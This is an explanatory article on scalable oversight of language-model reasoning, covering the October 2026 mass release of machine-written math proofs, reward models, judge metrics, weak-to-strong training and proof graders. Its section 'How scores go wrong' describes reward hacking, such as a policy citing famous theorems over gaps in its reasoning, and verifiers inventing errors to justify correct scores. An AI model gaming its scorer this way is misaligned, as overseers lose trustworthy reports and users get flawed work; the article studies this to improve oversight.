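# Scalable oversight of language-model reasoning: reward models, debate and their limits

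## Judging reasoning that people cannot cheaply check

Scalable oversight is the supervision of an AI system on work that its supervisors cannot judge reliably or easily without help. It is needed because developers improve language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, by scoring their answers, and a score is only as good as the judgement behind it. Checking a sum or a short factual answer takes almost no effort, but checking a long proof or legal analysis that a model wrote in minutes or hours can take a specialist days. Researchers have tried to address this with reward models, which learn from a modest number of expert verdicts how to score answers, and with debate, in which one model attacks another's answer before a weaker judge.

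### The October 2026 release

Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 machine-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an internal model produced the results, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. By OpenAI's own count, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer cite in *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

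Reading the manuscripts takes much longer than producing them. If a specialist needs a month to referee one, which is only a guess, a single reading of each would take sixty years of specialist work, and few people in any one field could do that work.

Errors turned up quickly. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Leech and colleagues counted fourteen more that had needed repairs by 10 October, a rate they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, came with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, while the rest had to wait for human readers to check them.

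The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of it for years and was about as well qualified to read this one as anybody, but she reported that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she wanted the basic parameters of a central construction, she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, which pieced them together from claims scattered over the paper. An expert therefore needed one model's help to follow a proof written by another, and if both models tend to miss the same errors, she may miss them too.

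The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who had argued with Alan Perlis in 1979 that proof is a social process, objected to the whole enterprise. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read, criticised and generalised it and absorbed it into their own work. This filtering depends on human attention, which is small and fixed in supply, so they think readers will inevitably fail to separate signal from noise if the literature is flooded. They call the release "industrial pollution". Announcing the paper in Number 10's *AI Proof Automation* (2026), DeMillo wrote that the flood had turned an epistemological debate into "an acute engineering problem".

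Aaronson had answered a related complaint about six weeks before their paper appeared. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics had condemned OpenAI, arguing among other things that mathematicians never asked for the work. Aaronson called the position that nobody should solve open problems with AI untenable, because it serves mathematicians' careers without any argument that it serves the public, and because nobody could enforce it. He also expected that people who came to understand the new ideas would find many uses for them. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, made a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He defended the human ability to understand mathematics but saw no merit in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) addressed the worry that the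 proofs give no insight, and hoped that research on how programmers understand code might apply to mathematics.

These replies counter the view that OpenAI should have kept the results to itself, but they don't address the problem of readers' limited attention, which Aaronson more or less concedes. DeMillo and Lipton's argument also has a weakness, because it conflates two reasons people read a proof: to learn whether it is right and to understand why the theorem holds. A Lean certificate does much of the work of checking correctness without any reader, provided that somebody confirms the formal statement is the one the mathematicians asked about. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, distinguished between the two in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes what Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority until he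 has studied the proof and convinced himself. Scalable oversight is mostly about checking correctness in the many cases where no certificate exists.

### Training a model by reward

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text, drawing one, and repeating. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, changes those probabilities. The trainer takes a question x and has the model (called the policy while it is in training) write several different answers. Something gives each answer y a score r(x, y). An algorithm then makes the better-scoring answers a little more probable and the worse-scoring ones a little less, and the cycle starts again with a new question. In its simplest form the algorithm moves the model's internal parameters in the direction

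(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over the answers. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, ∇ log π(y | x) is the change of parameters that would raise that probability fastest, and b is the average score of the answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, then b is 0.5, and the update pushes two answers up and two down by equal amounts.

This formula has no term for truth, so the policy moves towards whatever r scores highly. Because r is one number for the whole answer, a high score makes every step of that answer more probable, including the bad ones.

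Developers get the reward r from three main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a sample of answers. They could not rate the millions of answers that training requires, so a reward model learns to predict their ratings and is used instead. The weakness of this method is that raters reward what looks right to them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with a key, runs the policy's code against a set of tests, or checks a formal proof. This is cheap and consistent, but it only works for tasks on which a program can tell success from failure. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model scores each answer, often against written principles or a marking scheme. It can apply any criterion a person can put into words, for a small fraction of what an expert would charge, but any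 mistakes it makes directly affect the reward.

### What an answer key leaves out

Under RLVR, a policy can produce many correct final answers without having learned to reason correctly. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets 1/4, which is right, but striking out both 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. A program that compares only final answers gives the first solution full marks, and training then makes the trick more likely. The problem is worse for questions with few possible answers, since a policy that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning it writes before the guess.

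The value of a proof lies in its argument, and the final answer carries hardly any information. One of the October results is a theorem that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory, and Aaronson remarks that its truth was never in serious doubt. An answer key for that problem would have contained only the word "true", which every specialist could have supplied decades ago.

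A reference solution does not help much either, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no step in common. Moshkovitz thought that the Unique Games Conjecture might be provable using a code she considers natural. OpenAI's proof uses a newly invented code, which she called "alien craziness". A grader that marked submissions by their resemblance to the expected proof would have failed it. OpenAI had acknowledged the difficulty of judging proofs in February, when its model attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company contrasted these problems with short-answer mathematics and conceded that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

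Open-ended questions are even further from having an answer key. There are many good plans for reducing hospital infections, for example, and many good assessments of a contract. An answer may be accurate but badly organised, or clear but wrong on an important point. Qualified people weigh such faults differently, so even the expert label, the verdict of a person who has checked the answer, depends on which expert gives it.

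### How scores go wrong

When no program can check the work, the reward must come from a person or a model, and either can make mistakes. Developers can measure how often the judge is wrong by testing it on answers that experts have already marked, but the results apply only to a limited range of cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions or answers on which a reward model or judge was trained or tested and those it later scores. A measured error rate is an average over one collection, so it may not hold for another. A judge that wrongly passes one in ten flawed undergraduate proofs may wrongly pass one in three flawed research proofs, because the steps are longer, the cited theorems are more obscure, and the mistakes are of a different kind. The answers can also change while the questions stay the same. A judge that learned from human proofs may do badly on machine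 proofs of the same theorems. Training makes some of this shift unavoidable, because each update changes the policy and its answers drift away from those the experts labelled at the start.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Suppose a judge tends to accept any step that cites a famous theorem. Some of the policy's early answers will happen to cite one where it does not apply. Those answers score well, the update makes them more probable, and after many rounds the policy cites a famous theorem wherever its reasoning has a gap. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since the update rule favours whatever raises the score. Unlike ordinary distribution shift, reward hacking steers the policy towards the judge's errors, so an error rate from a random sample of answers, however carefully measured, can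 badly understate the rate on the trained policy's answers.

Something similar can happen without training, whenever people try to get their work accepted. Left to Solve, a website, invites the public to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems and checks the submissions mechanically. DeMillo reported in Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) that many of the accepted submissions addressed the wrong mathematical question.

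### Testing oversight where the truth is known

Testing an oversight method requires knowing which answers are right, but nobody knows this for the questions that motivate the research. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this problem that became known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model knows more than one group of people but less than another. A model might know more medicine than laypeople but less than doctors. Using the oversight method being tested, and without help from the doctors, the laypeople try to get good answers out of the model or to judge its answers. The doctors then mark the results. The laypeople represent humans overseeing a system more capable than they are, and the doctors' verdicts provide the ground truth, the standard for which answers are correct.

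Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment on scalable oversight in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects they did not know well, and questions about long passages they had too little time to read. They could chat with a language model that they knew was unreliable. Participants using the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did by themselves. Because the method was a simple, unstructured conversation, the result is a baseline for more elaborate schemes.

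Later experimenters often use a weaker model as the judge instead of a layperson, since a model can judge thousands of answers overnight. Others create the gap in knowledge by letting the model being judged read a text that the judge can't see. Either way, the experimenter has to pick questions whose answers somebody already knows. Concluding from success on these questions that a method also works on questions whose answers nobody knows means extrapolating across a distribution shift.

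### Measuring a judge

Suppose experts have checked 1,000 proofs and found 100 correct and 900 wrong. A judge who does not see their verdicts accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proofs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The 90 wrong proofs that the judge accepts are false positives, and the 10 correct proofs it rejects are false negatives. The judge accepts 180 proofs in total, so an accepted proof is as likely to be wrong as correct.

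Yet the judge scores well on both plain and balanced accuracy. Its plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but a judge that rejected every proof would score the same. Balanced accuracy guards against this by averaging the success rates on correct and wrong proofs. The judge that rejects everything then gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than guessing, while the judge in the example still gets (90% + 90%) / 2 = 90%. Because balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes, it doesn't reflect that the judge accepts as many wrong proofs (10% of 900) as correct ones (90% of 100).

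Two other measures do register it. The F1 score for a class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the members of the class that the judge identified, FP the outsiders it wrongly put there and FN the members it missed. For the class of correct proofs this gives 180/280, or 0.64. For the class of wrong proofs, where the errors change places, it gives 1,620/1,720, or 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.79. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. It runs from −1 for a judge that is always wrong, through 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, to 1 for a perfect judge:

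MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

with TN for the wrong proofs correctly rejected. Here it comes to 72,000 / 115,256, or about 0.62.

How much these numbers differ depends on how rare correct proofs are. In the next table, the judge is the same and only the set of proofs changes.

| Correct proofs among 1,000 | Accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
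|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 180 | 50% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 108 | 92% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Hard problems belong in the lower rows. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a little over 9%. If this judge had graded one attempt at each problem, and exactly those 372 were correct, it would have accepted about 698 attempts, more than half of them wrong. So a judge's balanced accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is little help in deciding how far to trust its acceptances in use, unless one also knows how often the policy is right.

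All of these measures describe the judge. A developer who trains a policy on the judge's verdicts wants to know what the policy gained, and for that researchers use performance gap recovered:

(result with the method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Suppose the baseline is the policy that wrote the 1,000 proofs, 10% of which were correct. Training it on the experts' true verdicts raises its accuracy on new problems of the same kind to 30%, which is the ceiling. Training it on the judge's verdicts instead raises its accuracy to 22%, so the judge recovers (22 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 60%, of the gap. This percentage should be reported with the size of the gap. If the ceiling were 12%, the gap would be two percentage points, and a one-point error in measuring the trained policy's accuracy would change the share recovered by 50 percentage points.

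## Training a reward model from few labels

A reward model is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it reads a question x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y), instead of more text. Experts find it hard to give such numbers consistently, but they can often tell which of two answers is better, so developers train many reward models on comparisons. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an expert prefers the first answer:

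P(y_better preferred) = σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

as small as possible on average over the experts' comparisons. If the model scores the better answer 1.1 higher, the loss is 0.29. If it scores the worse answer 1.1 higher, the loss is 1.39, and the update pushes the two scores three times as hard.

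This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a question doesn't change the loss. A model trained this way could rank two wrong proofs correctly without its scores showing that both are wrong. When experts have marked answers individually, developers can instead train σ(r(x, y)) to predict the mark, which gives the scores a fixed meaning.

### Answers, steps and critiques

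An outcome reward model gives one score to the complete answer, while a process reward model scores each step. The developer combines the step scores, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. The choice matters for long solutions. If ten steps each score 0.95, multiplying gives 0.60, while taking the lowest gives 0.95.

Step scores show where an argument goes wrong, but they need far more labels. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human step labels. The following year, *Math-Shepherd*, by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced human labellers with an automatic method. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the right final answer. If six of eight attempts succeed after step 3 and none after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake.

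The method doesn't need people to read the steps, but it does need an answer key to count how many continuations succeed. It can't label the steps of a proof, since every continuation ends with the statement to be proved, whether or not the argument works. It also gives good labels to invalid steps that lead to the right answer. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 would get an excellent label, since nearly every continuation reaches 1/4.

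A generative reward model, such as the proof grader in DeepSeekMath-V2, writes a critique of the answer before giving its verdict. Writing the critique lets the model work through the argument first, and a person can read its reasons. But those reasons may have little to do with the verdict, and training on verdicts alone does not correct that.

### From easy questions to hard ones

An expert who has no time to mark research proofs may still have time to mark exercises. Developers can collect labels on problems that are quick to check and hope that a reward model trained on them applies the same standard to harder work. This assumes that mistakes on hard questions resemble mistakes on easy ones.

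Hase and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only easy examples and tested it on hard questions, in subjects ranging from third-grade science to college level. According to Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, the easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gain from hard ones. That share fell when the supervision got weaker but performance with hard examples stayed the same.

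In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models. They trained process reward models on problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and used them to score attempts at levels 4 and 5. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with these scores solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test set. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% when the reward model chose among 1,024 attempts at each problem.

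Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models. They used a formula from educational testing in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability σ(θ − β), where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. They split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training on one group helped less on another as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

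This is a warning about easy-to-hard transfer, but it doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions. They note that Sun and colleagues found reward models transferring where answering models did not necessarily do so. Kordi and colleagues also measured difficulty for models, which had little to do with difficulty for people. On MATH, for example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated at −0.08 with difficulty for models. A set of questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models, which might explain some of the better transfer in the earlier work. For oversight, the relevant difficulty is how hard the answers are for people to check.

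A model can still learn from easy questions that it already gets right every time. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) used short sums that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had solved in every attempt, and trained it to favour the correct solutions it had written with most confidence. Its accuracy on longer sums rose from 10.6% to 22.4%, compared with 14.6% when it was trained to imitate correct solutions. On primary-school word problems, however, a version of the method in which the model judged its own solutions cut accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%. The model's rankings of its solutions had a slightly negative correlation with those of a stronger judge. In *POPE* (2026), adding easy problems to reinforcement learning on hard ones left the policy worse at the hard problems than training on those alone.

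Validation remains a problem on research tasks that people can't reliably judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that confirming that training on easier tasks transfers to these harder ones would require better ways to evaluate the harder ones.

### From a weaker model to a stronger one

Labels can also come from a model that is worse at the task than the one being trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used this setup to simulate people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels they recovered. The method assumes that the strong model already has some grasp of the task, so the labels only need to show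 what is wanted, and that the weak model's mistakes are too irregular to copy easily.

The results varied widely. Hase reports that on 22 language tasks, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, the share was above 40% when the two models were close in ability. On reward modelling, which meant predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, it was only about 10%. The last result is discouraging for training reward models this way, although the experiment is now three years old.

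Hidden knowledge may not fully explain the strong model's successes. Hase's slides describe a 2025 theoretical result by Medvedev and colleagues on simple two-layer networks, in which a wider student can outperform the narrower teacher that labelled its data. The student's structure leads it to learn real patterns before it learns the teacher's mistakes, so training has to stop early or the student will learn the mistakes too.

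Some recent work tries to remove the bad labels first. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage under distribution shift. Its remedy is a small network that learns from a model's internal activations which weak labels to trust. This helps only if the signs of a trustworthy label stay the same on new questions.

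Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, transfer what a small model gained from reinforcement learning. They rely on a property of training in which the policy earns reward but pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from its starting point. If such training reaches its optimum, then

log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

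where Z(x) depends only on the question. Comparing the small model before and after training therefore gives the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each question, and a stronger model can train on that. In one experiment, the trained small model scored 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the stronger model started at 56.7%. Imitating the small model dragged the stronger one down to about 50%, while training on the recovered reward raised it to 63.1%. But the small model had learned from verifiable rewards, so the method saves computing time on the large model without reducing the need for an answer key.

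### Spreading labels to similar questions

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels a fifth of the training questions and predicts the rewards for the rest. The initial policy first attempts each labelled question eight times, and a program marks the attempts. A text encoder turns every question, chain of reasoning and final answer into a list of numbers. *MemReward* then builds a graph that links each question to the seven most similar ones and to its own attempts. A neural network that passes information along these links learns to predict the marks. When the policy later attempts an unlabelled question, *MemReward* adds the question to the graph and gives a reward of 1 to attempts that the network predicts are more likely right than wrong. Attempts at labelled questions keep their true rewards.

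The method assumes that similar attempts at similar questions tend to get the same reward label. This held reasonably well on the benchmarks Luo and colleagues used. A question's nearest neighbours shared its label about 80% of the time, and the network's predictions were right for 83.8% of test attempts. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on ten benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and programming, and tested the method on three more from which the network had no labels.

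| Policy and benchmarks | 20% of labels only | MemReward | All labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, training benchmarks | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 69% |
| 3 billion parameters, training benchmarks | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 39% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, other benchmarks | 58.8 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 84% |
| 3 billion parameters, other benchmarks | 64.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 92% |

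Luo and colleagues emphasise that MemReward reaches 96.6% and 97.3% of the fully supervised scores on the training benchmarks. Those figures overstate the method's benefit, since the larger policy reached 95.6% with 20% of the labels and no predictions. MemReward closed 39% of the remaining gap to full supervision for that policy, which is a more informative measure. The results on the other benchmarks are better, but those benchmarks cover competition mathematics and social and physical common sense, all with short answers that a program can check. The experiments also used more labels than the 20% figure suggests. In addition to about 1,100 labelled training questions, every method used some 2,200 labelled validation questions to choose which version of the model to keep.

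To test how much the accuracy of the predicted rewards matters, Luo and colleagues flipped each one with probability p and left the true rewards unchanged. A predicted reward r of 0 or 1 then has an expected value of p + (1 − 2p)r. At p = 50%, this is one half whether the attempt was right or wrong, so the predictions carry no information about correctness. Yet the smaller policy's average score fell only from 68.1 to 67.1. That was still 4.4 points higher than training on the labelled fifth alone, compared with 5.4 points higher without the flips.

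On this evidence, most of MemReward's gain for the smaller policy did not depend on knowing which unlabelled attempts were right. Luo and colleagues attribute this robustness to the true rewards, which anchor the training, and to the comparison of eight attempts at each question. Random errors tend to cancel in such a comparison, which explains why coin-toss rewards do little harm, but not why the policy did so much better with them than with the true rewards alone. One possibility is that the policy trained on only the labelled fifth of the questions overfitted, and that noisy updates on other questions prevented this. Another is a peculiarity of the models. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, cite work in which Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved even when trained on random rewards.

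Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. When Luo and colleagues flipped 70% of the predictions, making most of them wrong, the score dropped by 10 points. When a fine-tuned language model predicted rewards from the same labels, the resulting policy averaged 63.3, below the result with coin tosses, possibly because the model's mistakes all pushed in the same direction. On the larger policy, simpler ways of filling in the missing rewards gained almost nothing or did harm, so MemReward's predictions may have mattered more there. However, Luo and colleagues ran the flipping test only on the smaller policy. They leave to future work biased predictions, expert-graded proofs, and policies that exploit the network's errors.

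### Learning from a few critiques

A comparison of two answers has only two possible verdicts, so a generative reward model can often be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly preferred the first answer, but because of its structure. It judged both answers factually correct, although a human reviewer had found historical errors in the second.

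Wang and colleagues estimated that 20% to 30% of leading models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They measured 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised reward model. On mathematics problems with definite answers, by contrast, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the incentive remains as long as training rewards only the verdict.

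Their solution is to compare the model's critique with one written by a person. Another language model extracts the main points of both and measures how far they overlap, using an F1 score. The reward is then

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but the overlap is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the overlap is above 0.5,

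where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. A wrong verdict earns nothing however good the critique looks, because Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques.

Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues train a second reward model, MetaRM, to predict this reward from the question, the two answers and the model's critique. They train it to minimise squared error on the examples that have human critiques, and use it to supply rewards for examples that have only a preference label. Because the model's critiques change during training, they keep updating MetaRM on new critiques of the examples with human feedback. They report that this method performs about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

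The method assumes that the human reviewer noticed the important problems. A model gets no credit for finding a real error the reviewer missed, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to supervise models on work that people struggle to check. There is also limited evidence that overlap with a human critique measures a critique's quality. Wang and colleagues checked this on 49 examples, where the cheap model they chose for the comparison agreed with the human annotations 42 times. It agreed only 24 times when it judged critiques directly, so having a human critique to compare against helped.

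### Rewards without labels

Some methods use no labels. In majority voting, the policy answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward confidence, measured by how strongly the policy's probabilities favour particular continuations as it writes. Both approaches assume that the answer the policy already favours is usually right.

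He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what such rewards do. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the most common answer. Training fully on the majority vote, with the same kind of penalty β for moving away from the starting point, changes this probability to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Each update in real training moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that training still converges on the initial majority answer as long as it remains the majority answer and each update makes it more probable. They derive similar results for confidence rewards.

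In experiments by He and colleagues, using majority voting as the reward at first matched training on true answers and sometimes beat it, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since every extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training made the model surer of its initial answer.

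Training on many problems at once is more complicated. He et al. found that small training sets avoided collapse, and that a model trained on problems it mostly got wrong could still start to solve two unrelated problems correctly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to a direction of change that the problems share. Removing this direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also worse when there were more training problems and when the initial model was less certain.

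Weak models fail for a simpler reason. Their most common answer is often wrong from the start. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on 500 MATH problems. Rewarding the majority answer raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 58% to about 74%, as much as training with an answer key did. The 0.5-billion-parameter model started at 23.4%. Training with an answer key raised its score to 33.8%, but rewarding confidence lowered it to 20.8%, and rewarding the majority answer lowered it to zero. Early in training, the small model's attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so the vote could only reward a mistake. Roy and colleagues got this model to 32.8% without labels by starting with easy problems and ignoring those on which no two attempts agreed.

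A model's earlier training can matter more than its size. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had extra training in mathematics, but a general model twice its size improved only briefly on science questions before collapsing.

Gorbett and Shirazi reward an answer for being probable according to a second, separate model. This also works for open-ended questions, where voting among answers isn't possible. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 70% of comparisons when the best second model was used, but also in 56% when the second model was untrained, with random weights. The method assumes that answers the second model rates as probable are good, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that long training might simply make the trained model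 imitate the second one.

### New standards and existing abilities

When a policy improves after training on few labels, either it has learned something new from the labels or the training has brought out an ability it already had. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on just eight problems, and its score on the 500 MATH problems rose by almost 30 points. Eight answers can't contain the methods for solving hundreds of other problems, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Similar models also kept improving when up to 70% of the answer key was wrong.

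Llama models with less mathematical training learned to answer the eight training problems much faster, but the 3-billion-parameter version gained only about 11 points on the test. Wrong answers in the answer key also harmed it sooner. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama model's reasoning often failed to support its correct answers, which suggests that it was memorising them. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem.

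How far a few labels can go in training a reward model depends on whether the model can already make the judgements they record. If it can already distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, a small number of expert verdicts may be enough to get it to use that ability when scoring. If the experts apply a standard it has not learned, such as how much detail a proof in a particular field may leave out, the verdicts have to teach that standard, and neither the model's confidence nor a vote among its answers can replace them. Two checks help to distinguish these cases. One is to randomise the labels, as Luo and colleagues did with their predicted rewards, and measure how much of the gain remains. The other is to look separately at the questions on which the model's initial verdicts differed from the experts', because eliciting its existing preferences would not improve its verdicts there.

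Abilities that reinforcement learning can't bring out have to come from earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens, or fragments of text, about mathematics, and then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. The model then improved with reinforcement learning even when majority voting was its only source of reward. But the worked solutions had all been selected for having correct final answers, so the earlier training still relied on labels.

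## Training a model to grade proofs

A reward model for proofs has no final answer to compare with a key, so it has to check the argument itself for errors. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a grader, used it to reward a policy that writes proofs, and eventually let it label its own training data. They start from the premises that people can find mistakes in a proof without having seen a solution, and that a proof is more likely to be right if many attempts to find a mistake in it have failed.

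### Learning from expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so they had it revise its work over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof,
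- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details,
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't score 1. This rule suits contests, but almost no research paper would get full marks under it.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any errors, and gives a score s'. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

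R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s' − s|.

R_format is 1 if the output contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier gets no reward for scoring it 1 and half the reward for scoring it 0.5. However, hedging between 0 and 1 doesn't raise the average reward. If a proof has a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0, the average reward is 0.6 for answering 1 and 0.5 for answering 0.5.

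### Checking the reasons

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 0 gets the full reward even if it invented every error it cites. Such an analysis is useless to anyone trying to repair the proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) shows that this problem is common in capable models. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the paper's collection, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'.

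DeepSeek's solution was a second grader, the meta-verifier, which grades the verifier's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the errors they cited existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these marks, then multiplied its mark into the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

Suppose a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0. The reward is now 1 if all the errors it cites are real, 0.5 if some are real and some invented, and 0 if all are invented. A badly wrong score also earns 0, even when the reasons given are good, because the reward's factors are multiplied together.

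With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The rise may overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier that measured quality had also supplied the reward. Some of the new analyses may have scored higher without being better.

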